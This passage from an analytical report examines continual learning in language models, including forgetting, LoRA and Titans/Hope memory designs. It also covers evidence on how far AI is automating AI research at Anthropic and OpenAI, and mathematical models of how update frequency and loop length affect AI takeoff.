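Each push is tiny and ought to do little harm. But Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If a weight gets nearly the same small gradient $g$ every time, the step is about

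$$\eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2}}$$

which has size $\eta$ however small $g$ is. A faint but constant push thus has as much effect as a strong one, and the model gradually unlearns words that the new material never mentions.

In models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, a one-line change to the training algorithm removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings (training was unstable in the eighth). When the researchers trained a model on Korean, combining this change with mixing in old material removed 79.8%. Repairing the damaged weights afterwards recovered less than 5%, so developers have to prevent the damage during training.

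That is a large gain for a small change, but it applies when the new material leaves out much of the vocabulary. It should therefore help more with learning Korean than with learning how another English-speaking office does its accounts.

### Replay, add-on weights and sparse updates

Mixing old material with the new is called replay. It repairs damage to old abilities because the old examples in each round push the weights back towards what the model knew. *MSSR* (2026) explains that replay is often the practical choice for large models because it changes only the training data. Developers can instead protect the weights that matter most to old abilities, but those are hard to identify among billions. Training the updated model to imitate the old one requires more computing and storage, and giving new material its own part of the network makes the model harder to deploy.

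Training on old material also has drawbacks. People outside the company that built a model often don't have its original data, and reviewing old material leaves less time for new material. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) compared three ways to teach Brazil's official clinical guidelines to Qwen2.5, a freely available model. Before the training, the model's average score on unrelated tests was 68.8.

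| Average score on unrelated tests | Less training data | More training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train all the weights | 66.9 | 64.1 |
| Train all the weights, with replay | 67.4 | 64.3 |
| Train small add-on weights | 62.8 | 61.1 |

Replay helped only slightly, and the model learned the guidelines less well. The replayed text was general web text used in place of the model's original training data, which might have worked better.

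The result for add-on weights is more surprising. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a large table of weights $W$ alone and trains two thin tables, $A$ and $B$, so that the model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical pair might hold less than 1% as many numbers. If the developer removes the pairs, the original model comes back, but the new knowledge is lost. While the pairs are attached, they can still interfere with old abilities. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) also notes forgetting with LoRA. Earlier researchers had found that LoRA learned less than full training but also forgot less. In the Brazilian study, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full training, so the comparison probably depends on the model and settings.

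Sparse updates follow more directly from the gradient formula. The developer changes only a small share of the weights, ideally ones that matter for the new material but not for old abilities. One version gives the network a large bank of memory slots and updates only those it uses unusually often when processing the new material. Choosing which weights to change is hard because a weight that looks unimportant may matter for an ability that nobody thought to test.

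*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) combines several of these remedies. It has the model generate material like its earlier training data for replay, trains it to imitate its earlier self, protects important weights and merges LoRA add-ons into the main model. The combination did much better than any one method alone.

With less training data, training all the weights cost the Brazilian model about 3% of its average score on unrelated tests. A company could live with that once. But if a model lost 3% in every round and never recovered it, thirty rounds would leave

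$$0.97^{30} \approx 40\%$$

of its original score. The losses might well level off, and a developer would stop long before that point. Still, good results from a single update don't show that a model could survive months of daily ones.

### Models that train themselves

Even if a model didn't forget what it had learned, it would need suitable material to learn from. In SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), the model writes this material itself. For example, given a passage of new facts, it writes out their implications and trains on that text. If the updated model then answers questions about the passage better, reinforcement learning rewards the text it wrote, so over time the model gets better at writing material it can learn from.

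Rewarding a model for writing training text that improves its test results addresses Karpathy's worry that models learn badly from their own writing. But the method takes a lot of compute, because the only way to judge a piece of writing is to train on it and test the result. The new training also still changes weights that old abilities use.

AISI cites SEAL as its example of a technique to watch. By AISI's standard, the self-editing model that The Rio Times covered is also still a laboratory demonstration.

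### Fast and slow memory

Google researchers have tried building the ability to learn into the network. In their Titans design, a small memory module changes its own weights as the model reads. Leaving out a term that smooths the updates, the rule is roughly

$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\nabla \ell(M_{t-1};x_t)$$

where $M_t$ is the module's weights after it reads the input $x_t$. The error $\ell$ is large when the input is surprising, so surprising inputs change the memory most. The numbers $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ control how much the module learns and how much it lets fade. In its original training, the model learns what is worth storing and what it can forget.

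The same researchers' Nested Learning paper (2025) extends this with a design called Hope, which adds layers that update at different speeds, between instant in-context learning and frozen weights. Fast layers pick up new information at once, and slower ones change less often, which should protect older knowledge.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. Models that used ordinary in-context learning forgot Manchu when they learned Kalamang. A version with three speeds of memory did almost as well as a model that had to learn only one language. The paper also describes a test of combining facts scattered through a very long text, on which Hope was more than 90% accurate at 10 million tokens after extra training. By Amodei's figures, 10 million tokens is between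 a tenth and two-fifths of six months' work.

But finding facts in a long text is much easier than doing a job, and the models were small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model 1.3 billion. The researchers also added the layers with different speeds to an existing model with 8 billion weights. Chris Paxton, a robotics researcher quoted in Transformer, compares Hope to Gemini 3 Pro, which has an estimated trillion weights, and thinks Hope is far from doing more than toy tasks.

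Bing Liu doesn't consider Hope a breakthrough and told the publication Transformer that the design is "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Google's tests didn't check whether Hope could learn new skills in real settings. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author, whether this was enough for continual learning, he said it might be, "but I doubt that".

### Do the pieces only need putting together?

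In this debate, an overhang is progress that is already possible but that nobody has made yet. The overhang essay argues that continual learning may be one. Models hold vast knowledge in their weights and learn quickly in context, but they can't move what they learn in context into their weights. Titans and Hope suggest that models could be built to do this. If these methods work in large models and no other major obstacle appears, AGI could arrive sooner than most people expect.

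The essay compares continual learning to reinforcement learning, which let models think for longer and seems to have sped up growth in the length of tasks they can complete. Continual learning could also let them remember for longer. If so, the change would be fairly sudden, because companies already have the large models and the computers.

A commenter on the essay thinks Titans may already be able to learn continually in a crude way, but pointed out that suitable training data seems to be missing. Developers train models for long contexts on books, PDFs and snippets of text joined together. Hardly any of it shows someone trying a task, failing, getting feedback and improving over several months. A model that hasn't been trained on such records has little chance to learn how to learn from them. Large companies could pay for this data, or use reinforcement learning on very long tasks, but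 both would be expensive.

There is also no cheap way yet to run the models. Hope can change almost all its weights for each user, which would lose the savings from running one shared model. According to the essay, developers will therefore probably start by either calculating updates in advance and sharing them among many users, or selling large companies their own versions trained on their code and documents. Google already lets business customers add LoRA weights to its Gemini models, but the customer decides when to train them and on what.

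*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes memory features as already widely used and weight changes after release as still under research. Some production systems update their weights several times a day, but they are built for narrower uses. Companies may also have reason to be cautious. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a company can delete a harmful document but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. It could go back to an earlier version, but the model would lose everything useful it had learned since.

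So the five meanings of "solved" are at very different stages:

| Meaning | Where it stood in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Notes and memory files | In wide use and often helpful, but can get worse over thousands of tasks |
| Very long contexts | The best results in tests with tens of problems; six months of work is still out of reach |
| Weight updates for one user | Available as occasional training; learning every day without forgetting is unproven |
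| Updates pooled into a shared model | Remedies for forgetting work in small models; no demonstration of sustained learning at the size of leading models |
| A model that sets its own training tasks | Laboratory demonstrations on narrow problems |

If Amodei means the first two methods, his forecast requires longer contexts and more dependable notes by February 2028, and both look achievable. Regular updates for a single customer also seem possible by then, since the developer can discard a bad update without affecting the main model. Published evidence gives much less support for expecting a shared model that learns from all its copies. Companies may have better unpublished results, but outsiders can't give those much weight.

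The overhang argument is strongest for updates to one customer's model, where the parts exist and much of the remaining work is engineering. Automated coders could speed up this kind of work most, which helps Kokotajlo's case. The argument is weaker for pooled learning, because combining the parts raises problems that no part solves on its own, such as which of a million conflicting lessons the model should learn.

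## Whether AI research is speeding up without continual learning

Kokotajlo expects models with fixed weights to speed up AI research, first by writing the code and later by running and choosing the experiments. If he is right, people's share of the work should shrink with each new model, and research as a whole should get several times faster before any AI learns on the job as well as a person does. If Patel's argument is right, AI will take over more and more tasks, but people will keep the work that takes months of familiarity with a project, so research as a whole won't speed up much.

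Both views are compatible with AI writing most of the code, because Patel made an exception for software engineering in June 2025. Coding figures therefore can't settle the disagreement. The overall speedup in research and the work people still do once AI has taken over the coding matter more.

As before, "without continual learning" means only that models don't update their own weights as they work, since research agents already share notes, code and written skills. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI credits its recent gains to such weight updates.

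### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It may be slightly low, because the tracing has gaps and other programs generated some of the remaining lines. Company leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

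The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's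 AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal July records into a hierarchy, with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of AI involvement. The index therefore depends on Claude's judgement of its own contribution. Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The result seems to be better evidence of how much work staff hand over than of how much sooner they finish.

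OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a one-hour job still adds a full workday to the total.

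The agents also often needed help. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Interns work under direction, so this is consistent with calling the agents "interns". But OpenAI's definition extends to tasks that would take a person several days, and these would take a day at most.

Outsiders can't check most of these numbers. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

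### From single tasks to whole projects

AI is strongest at tasks where someone has already defined success. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training runs speed up far less.

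Anthropic has also let agents run a whole research project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with each other. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

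Kirgis and colleagues got a much less encouraging result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

In Anthropic's project, the agents could check every idea against a score, while the agents in the two case studies had to produce something that would satisfy experts in the subject, which is closer to what a researcher does. Two cases can't support a general conclusion, but the results suggest that frozen models can search very well for a good answer once somebody has defined one, and are much less reliable at deciding what a good answer would be.

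It is also unclear how fast AI agents are improving at real research. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interprets progress on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI reports that agents' success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. This measure is imperfect because an AI classifier judges the outcomes and OpenAI leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. The success rate could stay level while agents improve if researchers delegate harder work as their trust grows. It could also rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn which tasks to avoid delegating.

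### Whether research as a whole is faster

Speeding up part of a process speeds up the whole by less. If AI makes a fraction $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. If AI instead doubled the speed of 90% of the work, research would run about 1.8 times as fast. (Both examples treat Anthropic's percentages as shares of working time, which they may not be.) Automating a large share of the work can therefore speed up research by a fairly small amount.

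Anthropic's engineers already produce so much code with Claude that human review has become a bottleneck, and staff come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. OpenAI researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025, so the record can't be attributed entirely to AI.

Staff estimates are much higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking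 the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. This can be true even if the poll is roughly right. An engineer may produce four times as much on a project while the company's models improve at nearly the old rate, because limited computing power, review and decisions about what to try hold up the next model. In mid-2025, an average speed-up of about two would have been enough to reconcile Patel's and Kokotajlo's dates. By this measure Kokotajlo's prediction has not yet come true, but it hasn't failed either, because he did not expect the large speed-up until after the automated coder.

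AI's abilities have been growing faster in recent years. Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles about every four months, down from seven. This speedup seems to have started too early to be explained by AI's help with research. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, began rising faster at least 18 months before coding tools started helping researchers. Popst relies on anecdotes to date when the tools became helpful, and suggests that companies may have got a temporary boost by scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point.

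A similar doubt applies to Mythos Preview, whose score was well above the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* considers whether Anthropic simply made a larger model, in which case progress might slow again once computing power returned to its usual trend. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic's internal benchmarks overstate its own models' abilities, and mentions an earlier calculation by Naam in which the jump looked smaller.

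Nathan Lambert accepts in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that models will become central to building new models, but he thinks continued friction and losses along the way will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a similar idea mathematically. It separates the help that a better AI could give to research from the part of that help that remains after the whole development process, and it includes a delay before any of it speeds up research.

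### Could the feedback sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how strong the feedback is. Tom Cunningham, who led the work, is an economist at METR. They looked for a self-sustaining acceleration, which means that AI progress would keep getting faster even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In their simplest usable version, this happens if

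$$r \times u \times c > 1$$

- $r$ is the return to research: the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.
- $u$ is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- $c$ is the number of points that AI gains for each proportional improvement in algorithms.

They take $r$ to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. They estimate $c$ at 6.5 from the relationship between computing power and index scores, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The feedback would then sustain itself if

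$$u > \frac{1}{6.5} \approx 0.15$$

This means each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. The two are 16 points apart. Studies at the time of the earlier model hadn't clearly shown any benefit to engineers. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, the gain per point is

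$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

That is about 9%, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers put the gain at only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would give about 4% per point.

The 9% is an average over more than a year of rapid change, and the authors expect the true value to be rising. Suppose all of the fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points. The recent rate would then be 17%, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list puts algorithmic efficiency growth at tenfold a year, not threefold. If research inputs still tripled, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. On the other hand, research inputs may now be more than tripling each year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the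 share of its research computing spent on running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. The result is a tentative "not yet", and plausible changes to the numbers used could reverse it.

Kokotajlo's argument, like the AI Futures model, doesn't depend on runaway progress. The calculation also holds researchers and computing power fixed, while companies are still adding both. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a runaway software-only explosion in 2026 than against his account of where continual learning will come from.

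The paper's distinction between narrow and broad abilities matters more for continual learning. Narrow abilities are those that help improve algorithms, and broad abilities are those the rest of the economy pays for. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones, so AI could speed up AI research while staying poor at learning most jobs. In that case, Kokotajlo would be right about research and Patel would be right about video editing.

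Cunningham and colleagues also discuss whether narrow progress would produce continual learning. They think it plausible that research agents would do well on measurable problems but remain less effective at major breakthroughs, including the kind that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. But they think an advanced narrow system might make such a breakthrough while trying to improve benchmark scores. Their example is a highly sample-efficient algorithm that updates a model's weights during deployment, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Kokotajlo expects much the same.

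They also explain why a burst of progress might run out. Suppose training depends on two algorithms, and AI can improve only one of them. If the total computing cost is the sum of the two costs, then overall efficiency $A$ follows

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

$A$ can never exceed $A_1$, however large $A_2$ becomes. Some improvements are also limited. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI should help most where answers are easy to check, as they are when the aim is to make code run faster. Continual learning may be one of the harder cases because it needs long trials.

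### What people still contribute

| What people still do | Would learning on the job supply it? |
| --- | --- |
| Remember what a project has tried and how its systems work | Yes, but notes and access to the code already supply much of it |
| Choose problems and experiments, and decide when to give up | Perhaps, but better training before release may also help |
| Review AI-written code and results | Partly, if familiarity with a project led to fewer mistakes |
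| Set priorities and decide whether to scale up or release a model | No, because companies deliberately keep these decisions for people |

The need for local knowledge seems to be less of an obstacle in AI research than Patel's argument suggests. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude found the single setting responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken a person two to three days. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar context in mind. At OpenAI, agents have become so good at solving problems with the company's internal research systems that one team stopped holding help sessions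 for researchers.

In these cases, the model could find what it needed in code and records, or by running tests. The companies chose these examples and probably picked good ones, but Patel's argument implies that such cases should be rare. The failures of past experiments are harder to use. In tests by Qin and colleagues, agents that kept their earlier work found good solutions sooner, but their final results were barely better.

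The larger gap is in research taste and judgement, which Anthropic describes as people's remaining advantage. To test part of this, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5 gave the better next step 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

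Anthropic had chosen moments where the researcher went wrong, which made it much easier for the models to do better. At 127 other moments where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The comparison between models is more informative. The newer model chose better than the older one from the same records, without months of experience on the projects. So at least some judgement about the next step improves with ordinary training before release.

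Neither this comparison nor the P-Zero results test whether a model can choose a whole research programme well. OpenAI finds that high-level planning still makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. This is weak evidence, because deciding to drop a project takes far fewer words than writing its code, but it is consistent with the company's statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

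Anthropic argues that AI would speed up research even if it never became good at choosing research directions. It reasons that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that a researcher who leaves this work to AI can direct far more of it. The argument is reasonable until researchers run out of time to choose well or computing power to test their choices. After that, AI would have to take over the choosing for research to keep accelerating.

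OpenAI has published how often people intervene in its agents' work but not why. The reasons could show whether learning on the job would reduce the need for intervention. If researchers mostly tell agents things that an earlier session had already established, better memory would remove much of that need. If they mostly step in because the agent has picked a poor experiment or believed a bad result, notes from earlier sessions would help less. It would then matter whether people learned to catch these mistakes from the project itself or from general experience that a company could train into the next model.

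## Whether daily or hourly model updates would speed up takeoff

If AI companies find a reliable way to train models on the work those models do each day, they could update a model every night instead of every few months. This is one way continual learning might speed up takeoff, since each improvement could start helping with the next one sooner. The size of the speedup depends on what the model learns from each update. A coding assistant that learns about a new software library overnight is more useful the next morning, but it may be no better at building its successor.

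### How often models change now

Major releases have been getting closer together. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted the days between them at seven AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Average days between releases | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 116 | 103 |
| 2025 | 55 | 52 |
| 2026, to mid-July | 29 | 35 |

These counts come from a personal newsletter and are rough. For example, Segreto wrote in July that Meta hadn't released a frontier language model since April 2025, but Meta had released Muse Spark in April 2026.

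If the gap between Anthropic's model releases kept halving every year, the company would be releasing a model a day by about 2031. Segreto's main estimate for OpenAI is 2033. He expects the industry as a whole to reach that rate around 2030, because several companies' releases add up. He is sceptical of these extrapolations. Part of the recent drop came from companies releasing small upgrades as they finished them instead of saving everything for one big model, a change they can make only once. Google's gap widened in 2026.

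In *AI 2027*, daily updates start much sooner, in January 2027, but they are to a model that the fictional company uses internally. Neither forecast includes hourly updates, so it makes sense to treat those as the limiting case of daily ones.

Release dates are also a poor guide to how soon a company can use its own improvements. Dwarkesh Patel notes that Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally since February 2026, four months before releasing it to the public in June.

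### A model that changes every few hours

At least one narrow product already changes several times a day. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives the example of Tab, a model from the code editor company Cursor. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept.

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor quickly finds out which suggestions people want. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give the model 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, take away 0.25 for a rejected one and give nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected score for showing the suggestion is

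$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. The model therefore learns when to make a suggestion as well as what to suggest.

This kind of reinforcement learning needs data from the current version of the model. Each time Cursor updates the weights, it has to send the new version to users and collect their reactions again. In September 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

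The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, then

$$0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$$

so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. Tab seems mainly to have learned when to keep quiet. That makes the editor more pleasant to use, but it's a long way from learning a programmer's job.

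In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a test with users, the code Composer wrote was 2.28% more likely to stay in the project, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many updates produced these gains, so the gain per update is unknown.

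Composer is a working example of pooled, weight-based continual learning, though only for coding. Cursor can update it this often because a huge number of users react to it quickly. The measured gains are modest, and they were reported by Cursor, which sells the product.

### What a shorter interval changes

Updating a model more often doesn't by itself make progress faster. Suppose a model improves by 20% every quarter. After a year its ability has grown by a factor of

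$$1.2^4 \approx 2.07$$

If the company splits each quarter's gain into 91 equal daily steps, each step adds about 0.2%, and the total for the year is the same:

$$\left(1.2^{1/91}\right)^{364} = 1.2^4$$

Users still benefit, because they don't have to wait until the end of the quarter for improvements. On average, their model is half a quarter's progress ahead of the one they would otherwise use, which makes it almost 10% better. But that advantage stays the same from year to year.

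The interval affects the growth rate only if improvements help to produce further improvements. A lesson that sits unused for three months then also holds up whatever would have followed from it. A simple equation can illustrate this, though it isn't a forecast:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r\,C(t-T)$$

Here $C$ is the AI's ability, $r$ is how strongly that ability drives progress, and $T$ is the delay before an improvement starts to help. Ability eventually grows in proportion to $e^{Lt}$, where the growth rate $L$ satisfies

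$$L = r\,e^{-LT}$$

With $r = 4$ a year, different delays give these results:

| Delay | Growth rate $L$ per year | Time for ability to double | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter | 2.27 | 3.7 months | 10 times |
| A month | 3.09 | 2.7 months | 22 times |
| A week | 3.72 | 2.2 months | 41 times |
| A day | 3.96 | 2.1 months | 52 times |
| An hour | 4.00 | 2.1 months | 55 times |

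Updating models daily instead of quarterly makes a large difference, and most of the gain comes from cutting the delay to a week. Updating hourly instead of daily changes very little, since a day is already short compared with the two months AI ability takes to double. Hourly updates would have a big advantage over daily ones only if AI ability were already doubling every few days.

The table also assumes very fast progress. With $r = 0.73$, which without any delay would give about the same 2.07-fold growth as before, a daily loop shortens the doubling time from 13.3 months to 11.4. So frequent updates would do more to speed up a takeoff already under way than to start one.

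### Learning more and learning better

$T$ is the delay before better AI starts to improve AI further, and it can be much longer than the time between updates. In the notation from the start of the report, Cursor's updates use a training procedure that engineers designed, $\varphi$, to improve what Composer can do, $\theta$. When Cursor's staff find and fix a flaw in the rewards, they are improving $\varphi$, and they work at human speed.

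A better learning method can matter much more than frequent updates. A model that improves by 20% every quarter is 4.3 times as capable after two years, whether the gains arrive daily or quarterly. If researchers also improve the method so that each quarter's gain is a fifth larger than the last (20%, then 24%, then about 29%, and so on), the model is about 15 times as capable after two years, even if the company releases only one version a quarter.

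The two kinds of improvement overlap most inside AI companies. If a model runs machine learning experiments and learns from them, it gets better at finding new learning methods. Daily updates to that model could shorten the loop that drives recursive self-improvement. Daily updates to a model that sorts invoices would do so only if some of what it learned carried over to research.

### Why takeoff needs ever-shorter loops to become vertical

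Some mathematical models of takeoff predict more than fast exponential growth. They often use an equation such as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

where $A$ is the AI's ability. If $p$ is greater than 1, $A$ heads towards infinity at a definite date. For example, with $p = 2$, $k = 1$ and a starting value of 1, ability reaches 2 after six months and 10 after about eleven months, and it passes every finite level before the year is over. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), isn't sure that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. People use these models to describe the period before some limit takes effect.

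Ord argues that continuous models of self-improvement leave out the generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes. A continuous equation assumes that every improvement starts contributing to the next one immediately, but real AI systems improve in steps that take time. If each step takes at least a day, no more than 365 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite at the end of the year, however quickly the steps grow in size.

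Growth can still be much faster than exponential. If the example above proceeds in steps, and each new value is $A + A^2$, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. Ability grows ever faster but never becomes infinite. Ord considers this kind of growth the default for a loop with increasing returns, although it looked like a rare special case in earlier models.

To reach a vertical asymptote, a system would have to go round the loop infinitely many times in a finite period. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who described such a process in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on computers and take two years to double the speed of those computers. They then work twice as fast and manage the next doubling in one year, and the one after that in six months. The total time is

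$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

and by then they have completed infinitely many doublings.

Ord's general result has two conditions. If $T_n$ is the length of the $n$th loop and $\Delta A_n$ is what it adds, a vertical asymptote requires

$$\sum T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum \Delta A_n = \infty$$

For progress to become unlimited in a finite time, the durations of all the improvement loops must add up to a finite total. This happens if the duration of the $n$th loop is proportional to $1/n^{1.01}$, but not if it is proportional to $1/n$, because $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots$ grows without limit. A large gain per loop can't make up for loops that shrink too slowly. If the loops shrink fast enough, even small and diminishing gains are sufficient, provided the sum of those gains grows without limit.

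Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get close to zero. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The quickest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that kept rewriting its own software around a fixed model would probably find some improvements and then run out of them.

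He finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would instead go through several phases. As AI takes over more of the research, loops shorten from human speed towards machine speed, and the growth rate climbs. Once the loops can't get any shorter, growth settles into a steady exponential, much faster than before, and eventually levels off as AI approaches some limit. Daily updates would belong to the phase when the growth rate is climbing, and could give it a one-time increase by cutting one loop from months to a day.

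Takeoff could still be extremely fast. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, a decade's progress would happen every year without changing the shape of the curve. His argument therefore counts mostly against models that predict a vertical asymptote, and much less against forecasts like Kokotajlo's, which depend on research running several times faster for a year or two.

It would also be hard to tell from early results which kind of growth was happening. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that could be the start of an asymptote or growth that never reaches one. Some measures could go to infinity while AI still lacked important abilities. Ord's example is METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. A system could do every task of the kind METR tests, at any length, and still be bad at continual learning. He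 suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Those figures would be more useful to forecasters than release dates.

### Does each generation have to start from scratch?

A software-only explosion could be slow if every new model needed months of training before it could help build the next one. In Forethought's paper on such explosions, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered how this delay might shrink. As Ord describes their idea, each generation of AI could find ways to train the next one faster, so the time between generations would keep falling. Ord expects it to reach a minimum eventually.

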